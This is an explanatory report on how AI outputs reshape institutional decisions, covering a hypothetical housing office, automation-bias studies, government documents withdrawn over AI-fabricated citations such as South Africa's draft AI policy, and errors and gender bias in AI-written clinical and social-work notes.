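# How AI outputs enter institutional decisions and change the questions people ask

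## How an AI output can change the next question

Courts, hospitals, councils and companies now put the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems into the files they use to make decisions. An output may be a score for a defendant, a summary of a patient's visit, a draft policy or a ranked list of cases. Much of the research on these systems is about whether the outputs are accurate and whether people trust them too much. After working with the outputs for some months, people may also start to ask different questions.

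An AI output can change how an institution frames a decision: which question people ask, which options they list and which considerations count. This happens in five steps along a decision pipeline, the sequence of documents, scores, people and procedures through which an institution reaches a decision. First, an output enters a file or procedure. Second, people defer to it or give it weight. Third, incentives and routines change to fit it. Fourth, the question or the categories change. Fifth, the resulting records and decisions reach later people and later models, and the process can start again.

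### A housing office and its list

In a hypothetical city, the housing office has enough inspectors to visit 40 buildings a day, and its job is to find buildings that could hurt their residents. The office buys a predictive model, and every morning the model lists the 40 buildings most likely to draw tenant complaints in the coming month. The first step, entry, happens when a clerk attaches this list to the day's assignment sheet. The model's target variable, the quantity it estimates, is the number of complaints. The office uses complaints as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for danger, which is what it cares about.

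At first the inspectors consider the list alongside letters from the fire brigade and their own memories of a bad stairwell on the east side. But the list is already on the sheet, it is usually right about complaints, and nobody has to explain a decision to follow it. Within weeks most of them defer to it, starting at the top and working down, although no manager has told them to.

In the third step, adaptation, the office changes its routines to fit the list. The manager needs a figure for the annual report and picks the share of listed buildings that inspectors visit on the day. Anyone who wants to visit a building off the list now has to fill in a form. The office drops the Thursday meeting, where inspectors used to discuss the buildings that worried them, because everyone already knows where they are going. These changes make it sensible to follow the list, even for people who privately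 doubt it. An inspector may trust her own judgment over the list, but acting on her judgment takes an extra hour and makes her figures worse.

At some point in this process, the office stops asking which buildings are dangerous and starts asking which will draw complaints and whether the inspectors have cleared the list. A building with a blocked flue may have tenants who never complain because they fear eviction. Leaving that building off the list is not an error under the new question, because it won't draw complaints. An inspector who joins in the second year learns the job from a form with a box for complaint risk and none for suspected hazard, and she may never hear that the office used to ask which buildings were dangerous.

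Inspectors mostly visit listed buildings, so most of the violations they record are there. A budget officer takes those records to show where housing is dangerous, and the vendor trains next year's model on them. If the visits also prompt neighbours to complain, the forecasts change the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. Lock-in occurs if the feedback keeps the category in place despite contrary evidence, such as a fire in an unlisted building that the office records as a freak event.

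Changing the question can also improve it. Perhaps the inspectors had kept to streets they knew, and the list took them to buildings nobody had visited in years. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) notes that AI advice can show people alternatives they would otherwise have missed. The problem in the housing office is that nobody compared the old question with the new one and decided which to ask.

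### Error, persuasion and full automation

An AI output can change the next question whether or not it is accurate. Even if the model forecast every complaint correctly, the flue would still be blocked. A better model may even make matters worse, because its accuracy gives people a reason to stop looking elsewhere. A model can also be badly wrong without changing any question. For example, an office that spots a faulty list and fixes it the next day goes on asking about danger.

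An AI output can change the question people ask without anyone having to persuade them. The vendor promised a forecast of complaints and delivered one. Nobody argued that complaints matter more than blocked flues. If somebody had, the inspectors would probably have objected, but a column on an assignment sheet gave them no argument to answer.

In the housing office, people visit every building and sign every report, so this is not full automation, in which a machine's output takes effect with no person in between. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that this kind of supervision can become a rubber stamp, with the machine supplying the framing, the alternatives and the default. Their definition of AI delegation therefore includes adopting an AI system's framing of a consequential decision with little independent checking, as well as adopting its recommendation.

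Practical power over a decision may shift even if the formal decision-maker stays the same. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, a conceptual article prompted by a model sold for cheap, rapid scoring and routing, points to thresholds and to the rules that send exceptional cases to a person. If only cases that score above 0.8 reach a human reader, whoever chose 0.8 has decided what happens to the rest, which is a form of agenda control. Hill also hypothesises that if machine evaluation becomes cheap enough, a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions may check them all, and may apply twenty criteria instead of three. Each new check would add another point where an output enters a procedure. Hill has no data to show that this is happening, and names conditions under which it would not, such as high costs of reviewing the results.

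### How readily people defer

Psychologists have studied deference more than the other four steps. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by wrongly following a machine's output without checking it enough, and an omission error by overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates worked at a simple flight simulator, tracking a moving target, watching gauges and pressing a button at points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced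 events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

Blind faith does not explain this, because the aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82 percent when it was 94. They also did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided students. A manager who looked only at the total would reasonably keep the aid, but would not see that its users had become much worse at noticing what it left out. This is the more relevant of the two errors for the housing office, because staff get no alert when a building is missing from the list.

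Experience does not reliably protect people from following a computer's mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent; among inexperienced radiologists it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The experimenters had invented the system, made it right ten times in a row to build trust, and then made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The figures therefore show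 how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and cannot be used as an error rate for any clinic.

Text-generating systems produce a smaller but clear effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT. Doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors scored 84.9 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

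Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the threshold that mattered was 25 percent. In only 67 of 560 assessments with AI support did they move their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and reversed a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7 percent of all assessments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine relied on online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in it, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did familiar work. But the mammography readers were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise alone cannot explain the difference. The *International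 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

The effort needed to disagree with an AI output also affects how often people do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The housing office's form for off-list visits similarly adds work for staff who disagree with the list.

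People also reject good advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularized the term "algorithm aversion" with experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err became less willing to use it, even though it still outperformed human forecasters. Jennifer Logg and colleagues later found the opposite tendency, with people giving advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with it scored 76 percent and those without it 74, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. Either the doctors discounted good answers or they did not know how to get them from the model.

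*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tried to measure both tendencies in a single task. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young, university-educated members of the public classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then were offered advice and a chance to switch. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure may be inflated, which would make aversion look stronger than it is. The public's total of 1,592 trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in about 45 percent of them). If every such round was counted, the total includes rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, and people who simply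 kept a right answer would appear to have rejected correct advice. The paper describes a filter that should have removed those rounds, and acknowledges that a refusal to switch may reflect confidence in one's own answer as well as distrust of the system.

So people do defer to outputs, but only partly, and how much depends on conditions that an institution partly controls. More important here, the researchers in all these experiments fixed the question, such as whether an aircraft was hostile or what a patient's diagnosis was, and knew the right answer. The experiments can therefore show an output leading people to a poor answer, but not leading them to stop asking a question.

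### Older accounts of measures that act back

The better sources on this are older and mostly not about AI. In the 1970s the American social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on achievement tests, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to test items.

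The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping kind" for a classification that changes the people in it, whose new behaviour then changes the classification. One of his examples was multiple personality. When a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, a patient typically had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis spread, more patients presented with multiple personalities, the average number rose to 17 within about a decade, and clinicians revised their picture of the condition to match.

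The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the rankings of American law schools in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. They call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Some schools moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes, whose scores the ranking left out at the time. Earlier rankings also influenced later ones, because the ranking drew partly on a survey of schools' reputations, and respondents had seen the earlier rankings.

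The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a change in what guides a person. The person starts with rich values that are only partly put into words, enters a setting that offers a simplified and usually numerical version of them, and ends up guided by that version. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier, and a year later she cares about her step count instead.

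Campbell and Nguyen describe different failures, and the difference matters for the housing office. In Campbell's, an inspector drives past all 40 buildings without getting out and ticks them off, knowing that some may be dangerous. In Nguyen's, an inspector visits all 40 conscientiously and believes that good housing inspection means clearing the list. Better auditing would catch the first inspector, but the second would pass any audit based on the list. The fourth step describes the second inspector's case. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) makes a related argument that the tests researchers run on AI models help create what they seem only to record.

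AI makes a difference mostly in the fifth step. A magazine ranking influences the next ranking through people, but an AI output can also enter the data used to train the next model. Beck and colleagues describe an ordinary example, in which a model suggests labels for documents, people review them, and the reviewed labels, including any mistakes the reviewers missed, train a later model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a less direct example, in which AI advice shapes what people do before their actions are recorded as human behaviour. Filtering machine-written text out of the training data would not remove this influence, because the data record what people actually did.

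### What would count as evidence

A case can demonstrate one step and leave the others open. The table sets out what would establish each.

| Step | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Manuals, contracts or case files that show where the output appears and who reads it | An announcement that the institution has bought a tool |
| Deference | Different decisions on similar cases when the output differs, ideally because researchers varied it at random | High agreement between people and the output, since both may be right |
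| Adaptation | Dated changes to targets, forms, staffing or time per case that follow from the output | Changes that were under way before the output arrived |
| Change of question | Agendas, checklists or written reasons from before and after, from which a consideration that people used to raise has dropped out | A different answer to the same question |
| Passing on | A record that someone can follow into a later decision or training set, with a sign that it made a difference there | The bare possibility that someone will reuse the record |

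The fourth step is the hardest to establish. A question that nobody asks leaves few records, and there are always other possible explanations, such as a budget cut, a new statute or a new manager. A comparison with similar offices that never bought the tool would help. So would a direct trial, in which someone gives the inspectors a plain report of a blocked flue in an unlisted building and checks whether the procedure allows them to act on it.

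Evidence of a loop must also show that one step feeds the next in the same pipeline. Deference among radiologists and retraining at a software vendor are not enough without that connection. The same standard applies to much larger claims, including gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans could permanently lose influence over society through many incremental handovers to AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who think the phenomenon important, concede that most studies so far record what people intend to do or say they do with AI advice, and seldom record what they do with it when a decision has consequences.

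## Policy documents built on sources that do not exist

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI and gave the public two months to comment. Sixteen days later the responsible minister withdrew it because several works in its reference list did not exist. According to iAfrica, a news site on African technology, no government had formally withdrawn an official document before over AI hallucinations, the false but plausible material that language models produce. Officials then had to explain themselves to Parliament, and their answers show in unusual detail how machine-written text gets into a government document and why the people who approve the document trust it.

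### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies developed the draft from an August 2024 policy framework. Its AI policy lead, Dumisani Sondlo, presented and championed the draft, Daily Maverick (2026) reported. Cabinet approved it for public comment at sittings on 25 March and 1 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), and the draft then appeared in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal.

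AI invented at least six of the draft's 67 sources, according to a letter, cited by iAfrica, from the civil rights group Article One. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives a slightly higher share, at least a tenth of the academic references.

The news outlet News24 exposed the references in late April. It called several of the cited academic journals "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). In at least one case, the journal was real but the article was not. The draft cited a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology* to support its category of high-risk AI, its plans for keeping data under national control, and its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. There are scholars named Schmidt, but none of them wrote this article. Daily Maverick found that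 the problem affected three of the policy's six pillars, or over a third of the text.

Daily Maverick's reporter infers that the drafters had loosely copied the tiered rules of the European Union's AI Act, needed European scholarship to justify them, and asked a language model, which produced an article that fitted the request. The department has given less detail. When Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft, he said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. A month later the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that ChatGPT had been used in editing the document, ITWeb reported. She said the department knew where the false references came from but would not say more until its investigation was finished. It had suspended two officials as a precaution, and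 some MPs worried that they would become scapegoats for a lack of oversight higher up.

Even when a person only asks a chatbot to strengthen a paragraph, it may add a new reference while smoothing the sentences.

### How an invented reference passes review

Malatsi told the MPs that his ministry had looked at the draft at several stages without seeing any sign of undisclosed AI use, and that nobody there had checked each reference. In an interview quoted by Whitehead (2026) in *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*, he said his office had scrutinised the substance of the policy and had taken the bibliography as given.

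A policy draft needs references to pass review. When a drafter asks a language model for support, it may return a reference with an author, title, journal and year, and nothing in the entry shows that the work is invented. Each official who reviews the draft checks the part they are responsible for, perhaps the legal wording or the cost. They can reasonably assume that the drafter read the works before citing them, or that an earlier reviewer looked them up. Once Cabinet approves the text, later readers have another reason not to check. In this way, a reference to a work that does not exist can acquire the authority of a government.

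This differs from automation bias because, on Malatsi's account, the reviewers did not know that a machine had supplied anything. They trusted a colleague's document, as people in any large office must. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have done little good unless they had known when it had been used. Malatsi has an interest in saying that his ministry missed something hidden, but he also conceded a "massive oversight", according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, and said that internal checks had flagged nothing before News24 did.

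Scholars were copying references from each other without reading the works long before AI, but a copied reference usually points to a real work, even if that work says something else. A language model can invent a reference to fit a sentence. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, cites a 2023 study in which 55 percent of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were made up. In a 2025 study she also cites, GPT-4o made up about one citation in five, and did so more often on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. All three models are old, and George notes that tools which retrieve a source before citing it invent fewer. The finding about obscure subjects still matters for governments, because few reviewers know the literature on a subject like regulatory sandboxes well enough to suspect an unfamiliar title.

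### Consultants, agencies and courts

In 2025, citation errors came to light in two reports that the consultancy Deloitte had written for governments. In August the *Australian Financial Review* raised suspicions about the first, which Australia's employment department had commissioned for about 440,000 Australian dollars. Academics alleged that it contained made-up references and quotations. Deloitte admitted that generative AI had introduced errors into the footnotes and reference list, republished the report and refunded part of the fee. In November a Canadian news outlet, The Independent, found false citations in the second, a 526-page healthcare report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador that cost $1.2 million, according to iAfrica.

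In May 2025 the Trump administration published a report on children's health under its slogan "Make America Healthy Again". The news site NOTUS found seven studies that did not appear to exist among the report's more than 500 citations. *The Washington Post* then found "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT can leave in copied text, in some of the report's web links. George reports the marker in dozens of footnotes, while iAfrica says only "some". The marker is better evidence of AI use than a citation to a nonexistent study, because a person can also get a title wrong. The White House press secretary referred to "formatting issues", and a revised version was online within hours.

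The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources that AI had hallucinated. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect, or about 5 percent. Some of these may be dead links or wrong addresses rather than invented sources, so the figure is an upper limit on how many of the report's sources AI made up.

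In every one of these cases, somebody outside the institution found the errors. That is partly because errors caught before publication never make the news, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Still, the cases show that reviewers inside two governments, an EU agency and a large consultancy let such references through.

Courts ought to be better at catching invented sources, since each side has a lawyer with a reason to check the other side's authorities. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material, had counted 2,022 cases by 5 September 2026. He thinks the number has levelled off. Lawyers may be checking more, their tools may be producing fewer fabrications, or judges may have grown used to the problem and stopped writing about it. The parties also don't always catch a fabrication in time. George mentions a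 US order that relied on non-existent cases and stood until an appeals court vacated it.

### The teen-pregnancy ruling

On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Its notices required grantees to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as the ability to understand how the body functions when healthy. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, stated in a declaration that she could not find five of the seven articles the notices cited, at least as cited. Two appeared to be made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

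Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned analysis, describes some of the real articles. The department had cited one on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the article measured rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with multiple partners.

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued on 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear" not to exist or not to support the department's claims. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that anyone at the department had used AI. Crosscheck overstates the ruling when it reports that he "found" that the citations do not exist. Cooper wrote only that they "appear" not to, in a preliminary decision made before the court had the full administrative record.

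Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred the department from carrying out the new policy while the case continues. The ruling did not depend on the citations either. His main reasons were that the policy's terms were probably too vague to follow, several requirements went against the evidence, and the department had changed course without explaining why. The parties were still filing motions in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker.

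The case suggests why an agency might end up with invented references. Congress reserves three quarters of the programme's grant money for repeating approaches that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. The department conceded in its own notices that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. Crosscheck points out that the false citations therefore appeared where the law required evidence and little was available. If staff did use a chatbot, they would have been asking it to support a requirement they had already chosen. Nothing in the opinion supports the opposite suspicion, that AI suggested body literacy in the first place.

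### What a correction leaves in place

Most of the institutions fixed the references and kept the conclusions. Australia's employment department said the recommendations in Deloitte's report had not changed. Deloitte stood by its recommendations to Newfoundland and Labrador, and a spokesman for the US health department said the substance of the children's health report remained the same. George notes only that ENISA's revised version corrected some links.

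All these statements come from parties with something to protect, but they could still be true. If a recommendation rested on interviews and genuine studies, removing six bad footnotes should not affect it. But the references may never have had much to do with the recommendation, and someone may have added them afterwards because a report must have them. It would help to know whether anybody rechecked the argument before reissuing the document. The children's health report was reissued within a few hours, which would hardly have been enough time to do that.

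South Africa did more by withdrawing the whole draft. Cabinet endorsed the withdrawal in June to allow what a minister called a "rework" (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). Malatsi also appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman. The panel is to judge whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound and which need revision or removal, and to recommend genuine publications to replace the invented ones (Mzekandaba, *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, 2026). Judging the positions reopens the policy, but the panel could replace the references without doing so, by searching for articles that agree with the existing sentences. Malatsi seemed to lean towards keeping the text when he told MPs that much of its substance "had not been widely contested" before the references came to light, though people had had only two weeks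 to contest it.

The policy's direction may also stay much the same for an innocent reason. In Mondaq's *The Hallucinatory Irony Of It All*, lawyers at Fasken predicted little change because the 2024 framework the policy was based on is still in force. If they are right, the main positions were written down before anyone edited this draft with ChatGPT.

Some of the withdrawn draft's substance looks likely to be dropped. The draft proposed seven new institutions. Head Topics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, a summary of Rosman's late November 2026 interview with the news site TechCentral, reports him as saying that the department itself recognised that the seven were not particularly feasible. The panel discussed giving the work to existing bodies instead. Rosman also criticised the draft's list of priority sectors, because naming a few almost excludes the rest. Both objections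 concern how the draft set out the choices, and checking its bibliography would not have raised them.

Outsiders cannot yet compare the two versions. The drafting team, which now includes officials from the Presidency and the State Security Agency, had until 30 November to give the minister a new text. The public will not see it until Cabinet approves it for comment. The department does not expect that before March 2027, according to iAfrica's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. According to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, when MPs asked for a briefing in November, the official in charge of the policy told them she had no mandate to lead one.

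Even with both texts side by side, it would be hard to say what AI had contributed apart from the references. A librarian can establish in an afternoon that an article does not exist, but if a chatbot had also proposed the seven institutions or the list of priority sectors, no catalogue would reveal it. An investigator would need the earlier drafts and the drafters' exchanges with the model, and would still have to guess which options the drafters would have thought of by themselves. There is no evidence that a chatbot proposed either in South Africa. But the cases in this section all came to light through references that someone could look up, so a draft with genuine references and a framing taken from a chatbot would not be among them. A fall in invented citations would not show that officials rely on AI less, because better tools may simply invent fewer of them.

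Disclosure rules address some of this. iAfrica reports that the Canadian government changed its standard request for proposals after the Newfoundland affair. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government may assess the risks of those uses before or after it awards a contract. Officials who had known that a report's references came from a chatbot would presumably have checked them. But the rule depends on contractors being candid, and Malatsi told MPs that a department also needs its own checks for when people fail to disclose, intentionally or not. The rule also covers uses of AI, which are much easier to list than the ways AI influenced a report. A consultant could truthfully declare "research and editing", and the official reading the report would still not know whether the consultant or the model had come up with its list of options.

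## AI-written notes in clinics and social work

Many doctors and social workers now let AI write the official record of their conversations with patients and families. The person who signs the record heard the conversation and knows that AI drafted it, so checking should work better here than it did for South Africa's reference list. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that 28 percent of US clinicians in a 2026 survey used AI for notes or billing codes, up from 21 percent in 2024. Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities in Britain were using the same transcription tool in 2025.

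### From the conversation to the file

KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes how an AI note-taker, or "scribe", typically works in a clinic. The patient gives permission aloud and a phone records the visit. Software transcribes the recording, and a language model leaves out small talk and arranges the rest under template headings, such as medical history, examination findings and treatment plan. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then goes into the patient's record. Some tools also suggest diagnoses, risk factors and billing codes, according to a market scan by ASPE, an office of the US health department. In social work, the tool can produce a case note or an assessment with a list of actions, which the social worker edits and copies into the council's system.

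The next doctor or the manager who allocates care then reads the note, and can seldom compare it with the conversation. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* summarises an article's argument that an AI scribe is more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer, because it selects and rewords what it records.

A template heading can influence this selection. Suppose a social worker visits Mr Hale, who is 83 and lives alone. He mentions a fall in March, the beer he drinks most evenings with the neighbour who brings his dinner, and how much he would hate to leave his street. The AI accurately lists a fall, regular alcohol use and living alone under the template's "risk factors" heading. The manager who reads the note asks how the council can reduce the risks, and considers a care home. If the heading had been "what keeps him well", the AI would have listed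 the neighbour first, and the manager might have asked who would bring dinner if the neighbour moved away.

Social workers filled in forms with headings like these long before AI. A social worker who writes the note herself has to decide what belongs under "risk factors", and may notice that the heading suits Mr Hale badly. She may be less likely to notice this if an AI scribe has already put three plausible items under it.

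### The same person as a man and as a woman

A summary can also differ depending on whom it is about. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman had Meta's language model Llama 3 copy each description with only the gender changed, so that Mrs Smith in her one-bedroom flat became Mr Smith in his. He removed texts where changing the gender would have changed the situation, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences did not match in length, which left 617 pairs.

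Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Meta's BART and Google's T5 dated from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. The older models' summaries showed some differences, and Gemma's showed the most. The table shows how many times some words and groups of words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

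| Word or group of words | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

On average the differences were modest. For men, Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms and 8 percent more mental health terms. "Complex" appeared about 45 times per thousand summaries of men and 28 times per thousand summaries of women, so most pairs would not have differed on that word. But some pairs differed greatly. In one, the summary of an 84-year-old man living alone said he had a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the summary of a woman with the same history said she was independent "despite her limitations". In another, the man's summary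 listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

A manager would probably ask what care the man needs after reading his summary, but might not ask the same about the woman, even if her summary contained nothing false. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one, so Gemma mostly omitted details rather than inventing them. A social worker's sign-off is a weak defence against these omissions, because whoever checks Mrs Smith's summary never sees Mr Smith's. Parker also warns that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain error.

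The models Rickman tested are small and now old, and the texts were no longer than 500 words. A model's wording also varies from one run to the next, although he found the same pattern in about 400 synthetic case notes. Llama 3's result shows that the bias is avoidable, and a council could run the same test before buying a tool. No social worker used the summaries to make a decision, so the study cannot show whether women would have received less care.

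### Checking and saved time in social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how social workers use AI transcription tools, interviewing 39 people across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British social enterprise. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, reported in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, and some were finishing work at five for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to look at a laptop.

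They had also seen the tools make serious mistakes. One draft referred to suicidal thoughts that nobody had discussed, and the social worker deleted the passage before the note reached the council's system. Other drafts described the weather or the family's pets when the social worker wanted a record of parents' arguments that were distressing a child. A social worker who was there can delete an invented sentence fairly easily, but to fix the second kind of draft she has to remember what mattered most in the conversation and add it.

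Some social workers checked every line of the AI draft, which could take up all the time they had saved. Others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it in. None of them thought errors had got into their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' work.

The public seems to care a lot about this check. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026), Jed Meers and colleagues asked 1,127 carers in England to rate a needs assessment. Carers were broadly content with AI notes if the scenario mentioned that a social worker had checked them, and much less so if it did not. They may have assumed a more thorough check than a two-minute skim.

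How carefully people check will also depend on what their employer does with the saved time. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average. He ruled out using the saved time to cut costs, but said that some other areas had given social workers more cases. Worcestershire council is consulting on cutting 22 social care roles and using an AI note-taker for the administrative work (Eichler, 2026, *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*). The council also faces a £98 million budget gap and plans to cut about 100 jobs in all, so it might cut some of these roles even without AI.

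The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that an AI pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up a Care Act assessment, which helps decide what support an adult receives, from 4 hours to 1.5. The pilot also cut the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. Some of Morgan's staff estimated that manual note-taking took up 30 to 40 percent of certain complex meetings. Saving that much would shorten a 90-minute conversation to about an hour. The other half hour cut may have been repetition, or time in which people eventually raised what was worrying them. The department presents the shorter conversation as a success and does not say what was left out.

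### Time and errors in clinics

Estimates of how much time scribes save doctors vary widely. In simulated visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a 69 percent cut in time spent on notes. Savings in real clinics have been much smaller. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which scribe users went from 5.3 minutes of note-writing per visit to 4.8, while colleagues without scribes went from 5.0 to 4.7, so the users gained only about 12 seconds over their colleagues. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports a study at several sites that found scribes saved 13.4 minutes in electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.

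Doctors seem to feel better when they use AI scribes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with usual note-taking. Effects on time were mixed, but some measures of burnout improved with both scribes. Both also made clinically significant errors.

TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* reports a comparison of 11 AI scribes with human clinicians, using the same recordings of standardised visits. Raters who did not know which notes came from AI scored the AI notes lower, including for thoroughness. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor who was not involved in the comparison, recalled a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe recorded that the patient was vegetarian. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes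 a cardiology draft that advised a patient who had talked about having had cancer to continue chemotherapy. If the cardiologist had signed it, the next reader would have taken it for a specialist's advice.

AI-drafted notes may omit facts more often than they invent them. In a pilot study, reviewers of 356 such notes found accidental omissions more often than any other type of error, according to *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) from HCC Buddy, a site for medical coders. HCC Buddy is concerned about omissions because nobody can bill for a condition that is missing from the note.

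### Notes that decide what a clinic is paid

In the United States, clinics earn more for a visit if the note shows that it was complex, and under some contracts they also earn more for patients with more recorded diagnoses or more severe ones. A fuller note can therefore raise a clinic's income even if it saves no time.

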